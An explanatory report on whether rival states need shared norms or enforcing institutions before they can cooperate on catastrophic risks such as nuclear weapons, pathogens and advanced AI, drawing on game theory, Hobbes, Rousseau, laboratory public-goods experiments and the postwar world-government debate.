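# Does cooperation on global catastrophic risks need shared norms or institutions first?

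## What are cooperation, norms and institutions?

A few dangers could kill a large share of humanity, and some of them come from technologies that states develop on purpose, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. States could lower the risk by jointly restraining themselves. Scholars of international politics disagree about what states need before they will do this. Some think states must first share norms, or common expectations about how states should behave. Others think states first need institutions, such as a treaty organisation with inspectors, and that norms develop around them later.

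Suppose two rival states are racing to build AI systems that outperform human experts. Both governments believe a slower pace would be safer, but each also believes that if it slows down alone, the other will pull ahead. The two have never agreed on an acceptable pace, and no outside body could check the laboratories or punish a state that broke its word. This is close to the real situation. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey they first drew up in 2019, found that no international law directly governed the development of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks). Self-regulation by companies and the efforts of expert groups had filled the gap.

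General calls for better governance do not settle whether the two governments should work first on a common understanding of what counts as reckless or on a body that can inspect. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) calls for better global governance across five very different dangers, but "governance" can mean either the shared understanding or the inspection body.

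### Global catastrophic risk and cooperation

Rhodes and Kemp define a global catastrophic risk as anything that could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population, which is now over 800 million people. The US Congress defines the term more loosely in the U.S. Code (2022), as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The exact threshold matters little to the argument over norms and institutions. An existential risk is the risk of a worse outcome, which for Congress means human extinction. Rhodes and Kemp also include a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress.

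The Code's examples range from nuclear war and pandemics to asteroids and supervolcanoes. The natural hazards among them pose a much easier political problem, because no state gains by letting an asteroid hit. The political scientist Robert Keohane provides terms for this difference in *International Institutions* (1988), which separates cooperation from both harmony and discord. In harmony, each party's policies help the others without anyone having to adjust. In discord, each party's policies hinder the others and nobody adjusts. Cooperation lies between the two, when interests partly conflict and each party changes its behaviour on condition that the other does too. One can then measure what cooperation achieved by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if each party had acted alone.

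Asteroid tracking is fairly close to harmony. Rhodes and Kemp describe space agencies and scientists sharing data openly, which seems to work well on the technical side. The two AI rivals are in discord, and both would have to give something up to cooperate.

Cooperation in this sense need not be friendly or even good. Keohane points out that predatory governments cooperate when they form an aggressive alliance. He also argues that one can explain cooperation without assuming altruism, common purposes or shared values, though any of these may matter in a given case. If he is right, shared norms are not part of the definition of cooperation, though they might still be needed to bring it about.

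### Norms and institutions

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a study of how moral ideas spread between states, gives the usual definition of a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" separates norms from habits. If a state leaves a weapon unused only because the weapon is useless, that is a habit. A norm exists when using the weapon would bring disapproval or stigma, or when leaders would feel that they ought not to use it. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, use nearly the same definition and complain that policy discussions often apply the word to instruments that are not norms.

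Nobody can observe an "ought" directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications as evidence of norms. For example, the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. The example also shows that a norm can exist even when a state acts against it, and that norms vary in strength. By this test, the AI rivals have no norm of restraint as long as either can speed up without feeling a need to justify it.

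"Institution" is used less consistently. Duffield (2007), in *What Are International Institutions?*, finds that scholars of international relations use it in four ways, to mean formal organisations, practices, rules or norms. He complains that people with different conceptions talk past one another. Keohane's much-cited definition covers "persistent and connected sets of rules (formal or informal)" that prescribe roles, constrain activity and shape expectations. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, use a still broader definition that includes rules, norms and even shared strategies. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, says social scientists now nearly agree that an institution is a system of socially embedded rules and norms. Under any of these broad definitions, a system of norms is already an informal institution.

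The dispute over what comes first is therefore partly verbal. If one scholar says that institutions must precede cooperation, another says that norms must, and both mean any stable set of expectations, they agree but may not notice. Part of the dispute is factual, though, and would remain even if everyone defined their terms. One such factual question is whether an inspectorate can do its job among states that share no idea of what they owe each other.

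Hodgson gives an example of how the definition of institutions can change a study's findings. The economist Claudia Williamson measured formal institutions by the constitutional limits on government in 38 countries, a measure that put the Nordic countries roughly level with Nigeria. She found almost no link with national income and concluded that informal institutions matter more than formal ones. Hodgson kept her countries and income figures, replaced her measure with an index of the rule of law, and found a strong link.

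Scholars draw the line between norms and institutions in different places. Hodgson calls a rule formal if a state's legal system could enforce it. That works within countries but works poorly for relations between them, where no court has a police force behind it. Crawford and Ostrom say rules differ from norms mainly in having an "or else", a sanction for breaking them. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) points out that, except in routine behaviour, one can nearly always find an "or else" of some kind, such as disapproval.

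From here on, this report uses "institution" more narrowly than any of these definitions, to mean an established body or formal procedure that makes, monitors or enforces rules. A norm alone does not count. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons show why this distinction is useful. Rhodes and Kemp judge the norms against both kinds of weapon to be strong. But in 2019 the chemical treaty had an organisation of about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological treaty had a support unit of three people and no means of verification. The narrow definition makes clear that the norm against biological weapons has hardly any institution behind it, whereas a wide definition would treat the two cases as institutions of slightly different design.

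### What "needs first" can mean

Someone who says that cooperation needs norms first, or that norms need institutions first, may be making any of three claims.

In the strongest sense of "need first", one thing cannot exist without the other. Checkmate cannot exist without the rules of chess, because the rules define it. Keohane treats state sovereignty as a practice of this kind. Only sovereign states, or organisations they have created, can make treaties, so a treaty presupposes that states recognise each other as sovereign. In this sense, some shared norms do come before any treaty body. But these norms are minimal, and rivals usually share them already. When Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Keohane described disapproval as "virtually universal".

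A different claim is that cooperation cannot start without norms or institutions. David Hume's story of two farmers, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), illustrates this. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's labour, but the one who helps first has no reason to expect help in return. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". A court that enforced promises might have led them to start helping each other, and so might a strong local norm of repaying favours.

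The remaining claim is that something cannot last, or keep working, without support. Hodgson cites the many Latin American countries that adopted constitutions similar to that of the United States. Enforcement of many of the rules was ineffective, and the results were quite different from the American ones. Hodgson holds more generally that formal rules always depend to some degree on supportive informal ones. Keohane makes the same type of claim about institutions. He accepts that states can manage a single act of cooperation with minimal institutional structure, but holds that anything more than sporadic cooperation requires institutions.

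Claims about what cooperation needs to start are easily confused with claims about what it needs to last. A car engine needs a starter motor only to start, and it needs oil to last, though it will start without any. Similarly, evidence that treaties decay where norms are weak does not show whether states could have signed them. The claims that norms need institutions and that institutions need norms are circular only if both are about starting.

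### Two games

Game theory can model the two rivals' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain its programme or build at full speed. If both restrain, each gets 3 (the "reward"). If both build, each gets 1 (the "punishment"). If only one restrains, it gets 0 (the "sucker" payoff) and the state that builds gets 5 (the "temptation" payoff). These values come from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, but only their order matters for the argument.

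| Outcome for State A | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A builds, B restrains (temptation) | 5 | 2 |
| Both restrain (reward) | 3 | 3 |
| Both build (punishment) | 1 | 1 |
| A restrains, B builds (sucker) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, States A and B each choose whether to build or restrain. If B restrains, A gets 5 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. Building is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Trust does not help here, because A would do better to build even if it were certain that B would restrain.

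A change in the payoffs would help. Suppose that a state loses 3 points if it builds while the other restrains. The penalty might be a trade sanction that an institution organises, or the stigma and bad conscience that come with breaking a norm. The temptation payoff then falls from 5 to 2, which gives the assurance game, or stag hunt, in the right-hand column. Each state now does best to make the same choice it expects the other to make. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, in that neither side gains by changing its choice alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint.

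A's choice now depends on how confident A is that B will show restraint. If A thinks the probability of that is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a hunter gets 4 for joining a successful stag hunt, 0 if his partner leaves, and 3 for catching a hare alone, so he needs to be more than 75% sure that his partner will stay.

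*International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post by a doctoral student in international relations, describes a disagreement about which game real states play. Realists, who stress that states have no authority above them, tend to see prisoner's dilemmas, so they would expect states to cut corners on AI safety even after agreeing not to. Constructivists, who think that shared ideas shape what states want, do not take the payoffs as fixed. For example, great powers of the nineteenth century often saw colonies as part of their national interest, and few governments would say so now. Much of the argument about norms is about which column of the table states are in, and whether anything can move them to the other.

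### What sets catastrophic risks apart

Trade disputes and fishing quotas fit the same two games as catastrophic risks, but a catastrophe can bring larger losses that nobody can undo. A state whose partner cheats on a trade deal can raise its own tariffs next year, but a state that restrains its weapons programme while a rival secretly builds may not survive that long. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier in many ordinary cases, but only if the states can expect to deal again. If the sucker payoff in the assurance game is −100 instead of 0, A needs to be about 99% sure that B will show restraint, up from 50%, before restraint is the better bet. The danger can also make restraint more attractive if the disaster comes from both sides building, because the punishment payoff then falls instead.

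Catastrophes are also an unreliable way to learn which institutions are needed. States founded the League of Nations after one world war and the United Nations after another, but nobody would be left to found an institution after extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to learn from it, so this point has full force only at the extreme, though it partly applies to disasters in between. In the discussion under *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, one commenter very tentatively guesses that most countries would lose any meaningful government after a war that killed 90% of people. The survivors might know which institution they should have built but have no states left to build it.

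Finally, a single defector can sometimes ruin the result for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes assurance games with many players in which one polluter spoils the lake for all. Suppose ten states play the game above and any one of them can ruin the result. If each state is 90% confident in each of the other nine, and treats their choices as independent, it should put the chance that all nine restrain at only about 39%, which is below one half, so it builds. Its confidence in each of the others would have to rise to about 93% for restraint to be the better choice. Disarmament may be worse still. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, as the Encyclopedia presents it, everyone in a group disarms except one holdout, who can then subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

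Whether a single defector is enough to cause a global catastrophe depends on the technology. One engineered pathogen could conceivably kill a tenth of humanity, but one extra warhead would not. Even when one defector could be enough, defection does not always lead to catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three defences: prevention, response before a catastrophe reaches global scale, and resilience that keeps it from reaching everyone. A state that secretly breaks a ban on dangerous pathogens gets past prevention, but response and resilience may still hold.

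## Why does each seem to need the other first?

The two governments racing to build advanced AI would each slow down if they were sure enough that the other would too. A shared norm of restraint could make them surer, and so could an inspectorate with the power to punish. They have neither, and an old argument holds that they cannot get one without already having the other. It has four premises:

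1. A state will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that its rivals will do the same.
2. That confidence can come only from a norm that it trusts its rivals to follow, or from an institution that makes them comply.
3. Rivals will come to share such a norm only if an institution already spreads it and protects those who follow it.
4. Rivals will accept and obey such an institution only if they already share norms.

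Suppose two rivals start with neither shared norms nor institutions. By premises 3 and 4, each requires the other to be in place already, so the rivals acquire neither. They therefore lack confidence, by premise 2, and do not restrain themselves, by premise 1.

The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is false for some groups. Many countries have courts that most people obey, though the people living there once had no courts. At least one of the four premises must therefore be false for those groups. The argument applies to rival states facing a catastrophic risk only if all four are true of them.

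People who want to escape the circle usually reject premise 3 or premise 4. According to an essay on world order in the American quarterly VQR, its author's colleagues all agreed that the order mattered, but had trouble saying whether institutions or community should come first. Supporters of world government expected institutions to create a community, while followers of the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr expected a community to create institutions.

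### Hobbes and the first covenant

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defends something close to the first three premises. He argues that among people living without any government, whoever keeps a bargain first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because he has no assurance that the other party will keep it afterwards. These people do not necessarily want to fight. Hobbes thinks each has reason to seek peace, and to give up as much liberty as the others will, provided they really do so. On this reading, they are in an assurance game.

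Hobbes thinks only two things might hold people to their word. One is pride in not needing to break it, which is close to what a norm provides, but he considers this too rare to rely on. The other is fear. Fear of God helps a little, which is why people swear oaths, but most people fear other people more. He concludes that agreements need a power strong enough to punish those who break them, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also thinks norms cannot do much before such a power exists, because someone who is modest and keeps all his promises where nobody else does makes himself prey to others.

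In the main case Hobbes describes, people create a power that can enforce agreements by making a covenant of everyone with everyone, in which they hand their strength to one ruler or assembly. But he also holds that if nobody can enforce an agreement that both sides are to carry out later, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. The covenant that creates the ruler therefore looks void, because the ruler has no power to enforce it when people make it.

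*Leviathan* contains material for several replies. One is that the parties may carry out the covenant as they make it, because each authorises the ruler simply by saying so. That may settle the ruler's legal title, but it does not give him power. He can frighten people only if enough others later obey his orders, and each subject still has to guess whether they will. Hobbes also says that fear voids a covenant only if it arises from something that happened after the parties agreed, because they already knew about the earlier dangers. But if that were enough to make a covenant binding, any two enemies could bind themselves in the same way without a ruler.

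Hobbes's answer to "the fool", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever breaking it pays, is more promising. Hobbes argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that a known promise-breaker can expect others to accept him as an ally only by mistake. He limits this answer to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance, so it does not directly solve the problem of the founding covenant. But it weakens premise 2, because it gives people a reason to keep promises that depends on neither conscience nor a court.

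The last reply is force. A conqueror can spare people on condition that they obey him, and Hobbes counts promises made out of fear as binding, so the conqueror needs no earlier agreement with the people he defeats. He does need an army that already obeys him. Hobbes's other example, a father who rules his children, suggests where a conqueror's first followers might come from. This does not help nuclear-armed states, because a war of conquest between them would be the catastrophe they were trying to avoid.

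Hobbes thought the argument applied less strongly to states. He compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he finds their stand-off bearable because each king protects the industry of his own subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* adds that he thought leagues between states lawful, and profitable for as long as they lasted, even with no power above them. So he would probably have rejected premise 2 for states. But his reasons are less convincing today. He assumed that ordinary life could continue behind the frontier forts, but it could not in a nuclear war. He also thought individuals were insecure because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. That was hardly true of kingdoms in 1651, but it is closer to the truth for states with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

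### Rousseau and the people who do not exist yet

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau gives a reason for premise 4 that has little to do with mistrust. Good laws demand continual sacrifices, and people judge any plan by their own interest. They would understand why the sacrifices were worthwhile only after living under those laws long enough to acquire what he calls a social spirit. For a new people to choose good laws, "the effect would have to become the cause", because they would already need the social spirit that those laws produce.

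Rousseau's solution is a "legislator" who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them, since the people must still vote freely. He cannot use force because his office gives him no command over anyone, and he cannot use argument because the people cannot yet follow it. Rousseau says founders in this position have always attributed their own wisdom to the gods. It also helps if the legislator has nothing to gain. Lycurgus gave up the throne before giving Sparta its laws, and most Greek towns used to have foreigners write theirs.

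This only moves the difficulty, because the people must already revere the same gods and believe the man who speaks for them. Rousseau more or less concedes the point a few chapters later, where he says that a people ready for laws already has some tie of origin, interest or convention. Including interest is important, because two rival states with no common origin and few common customs still share at least one interest if a war or an escaped pathogen could destroy both.

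Rousseau also wrote about the problem between states. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation, with a congress to settle disputes and a joint army to use against any member that defied it. Rousseau thought that if this federation existed for a single day it would last forever, because every prince would see how much he gained, but that the princes would never form it. *“Abstract” and “Judgment” of Saint-Pierre's Project for Perpetual Peace in Europe*, from Classics of Strategy, explains that he thought this because princes want more territory and more absolute power at home, and overrate their chances in war. They also care about being stronger than each other, so a benefit that all of them receive equally counts for little. Rousseau concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that only a revolution could establish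 the federation, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent.

The claim that the federation would last forever is surely too optimistic, but the case is useful because it clearly separates the problem of starting a federation from the problem of making it last. The Latin American constitutions that Hodgson discusses had the opposite problem. Governments adopted them readily and then failed to make them work.

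### Who pays for the enforcer?

The political scientist Robert Bates argued in *Contra Contractarianism* (1988) that creating an institution is itself a collective action problem. An institution that helps everyone also helps those who did nothing to create it, so each would rather leave the work to others. This problem would remain even if everyone, unlike Rousseau's vain and short-sighted princes, were clear-headed and agreed that the institution would benefit them all.

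Suppose ten states are considering an inspectorate, and each $1 million a state spends on it brings every one of the ten a benefit worth $0.4 million. The group gains $4 million for each million spent, so the states should build it. But a state that spends $1 million gets back only $0.4 million, whatever the others do, so each state prefers not to pay. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The states wanted an inspectorate to help them escape such dilemmas, but it cannot help with this one because they have not built it yet.

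A similar problem continues after the founding. Somebody has to accuse the cheats and impose sanctions, and whoever does so suffers some harm, such as lost trade or an angry neighbour. A state that keeps the rules but leaves the policing to others does better than one that does both. Social scientists call this second-order free-riding. If every law-abiding state does it, nobody polices the rules and breaking them becomes profitable. The states could agree to punish those who fail to punish, but this would also harm the punishers, so each state would again be tempted to leave it to others.

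Theories that start from self-interested actors have particular trouble here. *Rational choice institutionalism* (2016) says they need a good deal of "boot-strapping". They have to explain how rules could emerge from people with conflicting purposes, and then why people with no inherent interest in stable rules would enforce them. Rakner (1996), in *Rational choice and the problem of institutions*, asked whether such theories can explain how institutions form and change, using Bates's work as the test case.

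The regress is probably less serious than it looks, because enforcement takes less effort as more people comply. A credible threat that nobody tests takes almost no effort to maintain. Enforcement is hardest at the beginning, when many parties are still breaking the rules, so second-order free-riding is mostly a problem of getting started. Laboratory experiments allow a rough check of how large this problem is.

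### When players can choose to be policed

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published one such experiment in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). They put 84 people into seven populations of 12, who played anonymously for 30 rounds. In every round, each player first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. If all 12 players were in the same group, a player who put in one token got back only about 0.13 tokens, but if everyone put in all 20, each received 32.

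Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Players in the sanctioning group saw what each member had contributed and could spend these tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If nobody punished, a player could earn 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

At first only 37% of players chose the sanctioning group, and they did worse there, earning about 37 tokens a round before round 5 against 43 in the other group. By the last round 93% were in the sanctioning group. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum, while the few players left in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. The sanctioning group prospered even though most of its cooperators were second-order free-riders, with only about 22% of high contributors punishing low contributors.

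These figures come from Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). The result met all their criteria for replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64% of players were in the sanctioning group at the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than other players. The early reluctance to join the sanctioning group did not replicate well, as a majority in every laboratory, between 53% and 69%, chose it in the first round.

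This is evidence against a strict version of premise 4, since strangers who could not talk to each other accepted an institution that could hurt them. It is also some evidence against the more pessimistic accounts of second-order free-riding. But it does not answer Bates's argument, because the experimenters had already designed the institution, paid for it and made every contribution visible. The players only had to join it and run it.

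The sanctioning group also shared its gains only among its members, which gave outsiders a good reason to join. By contrast, if most states restrain their work on dangerous pathogens, a state that stays out of the agreement gets much of the reduction in risk without having to restrain its own.

Norms did play a part. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, credits the outcome to players with a strong disposition to cooperate, who contributed heavily and punished free-riders harshly in the early rounds until they had established a "cooperative culture". So the institution seems to have needed some people who already held the norm, though nothing like a consensus. In a version with punishment only, Gürerk also found that newcomers were less reluctant to join if they first saw how earlier players had fared, and full cooperation came sooner. A record of success seems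 to have partly taken the place of shared values.

### The same rules in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, imposed the same rules on students from very different countries. The 1,120 undergraduates, from 16 cities, were similar in age and mostly middle class, and they played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member, as in the inspectorate example. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Punishment again cost one token for every three it took away.

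Contributions shrank over time almost everywhere without punishment. When punishment was possible, they held steady or rose, but their levels differed widely between cities. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for seven of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
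| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The cities differed much more in how students used punishment than in how much they contributed without it. When nobody could punish, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, and students in Melbourne contributed least of all 16 groups. The left-hand column therefore does not support the idea that students in the lower rows were just less cooperative people.

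In every city, students punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, sometimes just as severely. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment and think revenge explains much of it, because students who had just been punished did more of it in the next round. Average contributions tended to be lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. The chance to punish raised contributions, at least weakly, in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

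To see whether norms could explain the pattern, Herrmann and colleagues used a survey of how justifiable people in each country found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They also used an index of the rule of law. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people condemned such cheating less and where the rule of law was weaker. They conclude that informal sanctions and formal law enforcement complement each other, so citizens' disapproval is more effective in a society with good courts.

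This is about the best laboratory support for the idea that institutions depend on norms, because identical rules achieved nothing in some places. Still, the evidence is a correlation across 15 countries, and other national traits, such as individualism, also predicted antisocial punishment. The results may also depend on the experimenters having imposed punishment instead of letting people choose it. Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi (2021), in *Culture and prevalence of sanctioning institutions*, let players in Germany and Turkey choose, and players in both countries clearly preferred the sanctioning institution. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison with the poor result in Istanbul, but the Turkish finding suggests that a city's low average does not reflect a fixed trait of its people.

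Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2025), in *The seeds of success*, found that some groups in their Istanbul experiment happened to begin with higher contributions than others, and that these early differences persisted. They argue that comparisons between societies mislead when researchers overlook such variation.

*The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* reports that people in Morocco and Turkey cooperated less in one-shot games than people in the United States and Britain. The gap came mostly from different beliefs about what others would do, and much less from different preferences about cooperating. If the same is true of rival states, they may not need to share values before they build an institution. They may only need to expect more cooperation from each other, and inspections can change expectations faster than they can change values.

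### From students to states

Experiments like these can refute universal claims. The players who moved to the sanctioning group are a counterexample to the claim that strangers never accept an enforcer unless they already share strong norms, and the students in Athens are a counterexample to the claim that the right rules work anywhere. But these counterexamples come from students, so either claim could still be true of states.

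Some of the differences make cooperation easier for states, which are few, know each other, can talk, and can design their own institutions. Others make it much harder. Punishers in the experiment lost only a third as much as they took from their targets, and Lo Iacono and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much punishers would have to lose before the sanctioning group's advantage disappeared. Punishing a nuclear-armed state might harm the punisher as much as the target. The players could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas a state can hide a laboratory from other states.

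Most importantly, Lo Iacono and colleagues, like the original experimenters, gave every player 1,000 tokens at the start to minimise the risk of bankruptcy. That let players survive the early rounds, when the sanctioning group lost money. A state that fears for its survival may be unwilling to accept such losses while it learns.

### Where the circle is weakest

In premises 3 and 4, rivals either have norms and institutions or lack them, but both come in degrees. If each is scored from 0 to 10 and can grow to one point above the other, rivals starting from nothing can develop a norm of strength 1, then an institution of strength 2, then a norm of strength 3, and so on up to 10. Each depends heavily on the other at every stage, yet both grow. The circle holds only if neither can grow when both are at zero, and evidence that norms and institutions strengthen each other does not show that.

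A defender of the circle can reply that restraint does not come in degrees. In the assurance game, a state restrains itself only once its confidence in its rival passes a threshold, which was 50% in the earlier example. A weak norm that raises its confidence from 20% to 40% does not change its behavior, and the rivals may give up on a norm that never changes what anyone does. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the restraint on offer is large. If the states try something small enough that a cheat could not ruin the other side, such as a visit to a single laboratory, being cheated does less harm, so they need less confidence to go ahead. Proposals to build institutions in small steps depend on this lower threshold.

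The other weakness is the step from "cannot last without" to "cannot start without". Players in the sanction-free group of the 2006 experiment contributed 7.2 tokens on average in the first round and 3.2 in the last. They showed some willingness to cooperate without enforcement at first, but it declined, which supports the claim that norms need institutions to last. The students in Athens had a working system of punishment from the first round of that treatment but did not benefit from it, which supports the claim that institutions need norms to work. Neither result shows that one cannot begin without the other. If a norm can start alone and then fades, rivals have a limited time to build an institution before the norm is gone.

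This evidence is limited because the students arrived already willing to cooperate, and they came from places with schools, police and courts. No experiment can recruit people who have never lived under an institution. Rival states also have existing ties, such as ambassadors and trade agreements, but it is hard to say how much of the trust behind those ties carries over to cooperation on weapons.

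Bates's argument withstands these objections better than the others because it is about how an institution gets started. But it assumes that no single state gains enough to make paying for the institution alone worthwhile. If one of the ten states in the example got back $1.2 million for every million it spent, it would pay regardless of what the others did. Such a return is quite plausible for a catastrophic risk, and any large state could afford the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget by itself. But an inspectorate also requires each state to open its laboratories and accept limits on what it does there. That is a larger burden than the budget, and no state can take it on for another.

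## Must a world community come before common institutions?

After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Americans had a policy debate about premise 4, the claim that rivals will accept and obey an institution only if they already share norms. Supporters of world government rejected the premise and wanted to establish one as soon as possible. Their critics accepted it and thought a world government without a world community would collapse or become a tyranny. They believed the community had to grow first, through shared work and experience.

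World government was briefly a popular cause in the United States. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52% of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force, while 24% opposed this. Five groups merged the next year to form the United World Federalists, which had 45,000 members by 1949. Connecticut voters backed its position in 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467. The movement then faded in the anti-communist climate of the McCarthy years. Yoder partly blames the federalists themselves, who said that anything short of federation was suicidal but settled for supporting the United Nations. Many Americans evidently liked the idea of a world government, but we can't tell from these results whether they would have obeyed one when it ruled against them, or what people in the Soviet Union thought.

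### The case for starting with government

Emery Reves gave the simplest version of the institutions-first view in *The Anatomy of Peace*. His critic Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, quotes the book's central claim that wars occur wherever groups of equal sovereignty come into contact, and cease the moment those groups transfer their sovereignty to a larger unit. If Reves was right, states need only a common authority, and do not have to like or understand each other before they unite.

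Yoder also quotes the American statesman Elihu Root, who had earlier made a milder case. Root thought that most people already opposed war but that their opinion had lacked "adequate institutions to give it effect". He therefore assumed that the norm came first and that only the institution was missing.

Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (1946), members of a Chicago committee drafting a world constitution, developed the view further in a radio discussion, *The Making of World Government*. They argued that the United Nations could not keep the peace because it dealt only with governments. Rexford Tugwell, a political scientist, cited Alexander Hamilton's point that enforcing a law against a government would be an act of war. A court can imprison a person without attacking that person's country. So a world government would need laws that bound individuals directly, and its own courts and executive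 to apply them. This is probably the best argument for putting institutions first, because it explains why leagues of states failed without assuming that their members lacked shared values.

The committee members wanted this government to do much more than prevent war. It would manage trade, limit what states could do about immigration, and guarantee economic as well as political rights. The philosopher Mortimer Adler thought a government meant only to prevent war might come into being but would not last. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian-born professor of humanities, gave a more practical reason. Americans felt exposed only to the new weapons, he said, but most other nations could suffer any kind of destruction. To them, a plan aimed mainly at atomic war would look like an insurance policy for which Americans paid no premium.

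When Adler asked whether world government was possible, Borgese replied, "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible." This does not follow, since a patient may need a drug that nobody has invented. Borgese saw little immediate chance of success. His better argument was that almost every government, including the Soviet one, now described itself as democratic. He accepted that this might be lip service, but thought that a common political language presupposed some common belief, and so a world community of a kind. Borgese came close to accepting premise 4 here, because he defended the plan by claiming that the community already existed.

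But governments can use the same word for different things. Scheuerman's *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists* reports that the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the same moral idea could mean different things to an American, a Russian and an Indian. The political scientist Inis Claude wrote in a 1974 VQR essay that ambiguous terms had let governments sign the United Nations Charter in 1945 without agreeing on its purposes. Their differences over justice, colonialism and collective sanctions widened afterwards.

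### The case for starting with community

Reinhold Niebuhr made the community-first case before Hiroshima. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he argued that governments express and perfect the unity of a community but "do not create what they must presuppose". He did not deny that laws need force behind them, but he argued that force is only a tool of authority and cannot give a government that authority.

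Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a city of a million people has 3,000 police officers. Each officer has about three people to deal with if 1% of residents defy a law, but about 167 if half do. The police can therefore enforce the law only while most people obey it without them. Niebuhr returned to the subject in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). As Scheuerman recounts, he held there that people obey laws mainly because their community accepts them, and only secondarily because the state might use force.

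Niebuhr thought this acceptance came from history. Nations usually had an ethnic core and a common tradition, and often the memory of a common enemy. The House of Orange, for example, owed its prestige to the Dutch struggle for independence from Spain. The world as a whole had only two bonds, both weak: a vaguely universal element in its moral ideals and a fear of anarchy. Since a society with less cohesion needs more coercion, a world government would have to begin with more coercion than justice allows. If it sacrificed too much justice, people would find its rule too oppressive for it to last.

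Fagley, writing about what Protestant churches should support, warned that a world government might be tyrannical or weak, and that either could lead to a worldwide civil war as destructive as a war between states. He cited the Yale scholar William Fox, who cautioned against creating a world monopoly of force before there was a community of values for it to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar objection to Kenneth Waltz, a later realist, who thought resistance to an inescapable world tyranny might bring constant civil wars.

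Morgenthau did not go as far as Waltz. He thought anyone who cared about human survival should work towards a world state, but that it needed a worldwide society first. That society, in his view, would provide two conditions found in stable countries. People there belong to several groups at once, so someone's opponent in one dispute may be their ally in the next, which limits how far either will go. They also expect a reasonably fair hearing, so they can put up with losing. Scheuerman reports that Morgenthau found neither condition well enough developed between nations, where national loyalty usually came before every other tie.

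Morgenthau also borrowed three tests from John Stuart Mill. People must be willing to accept a government, to do what is necessary to keep it standing, and to let it carry out its purposes. The first test is about starting a government, but most of the community-first case depends on the other two, which are about keeping it going.

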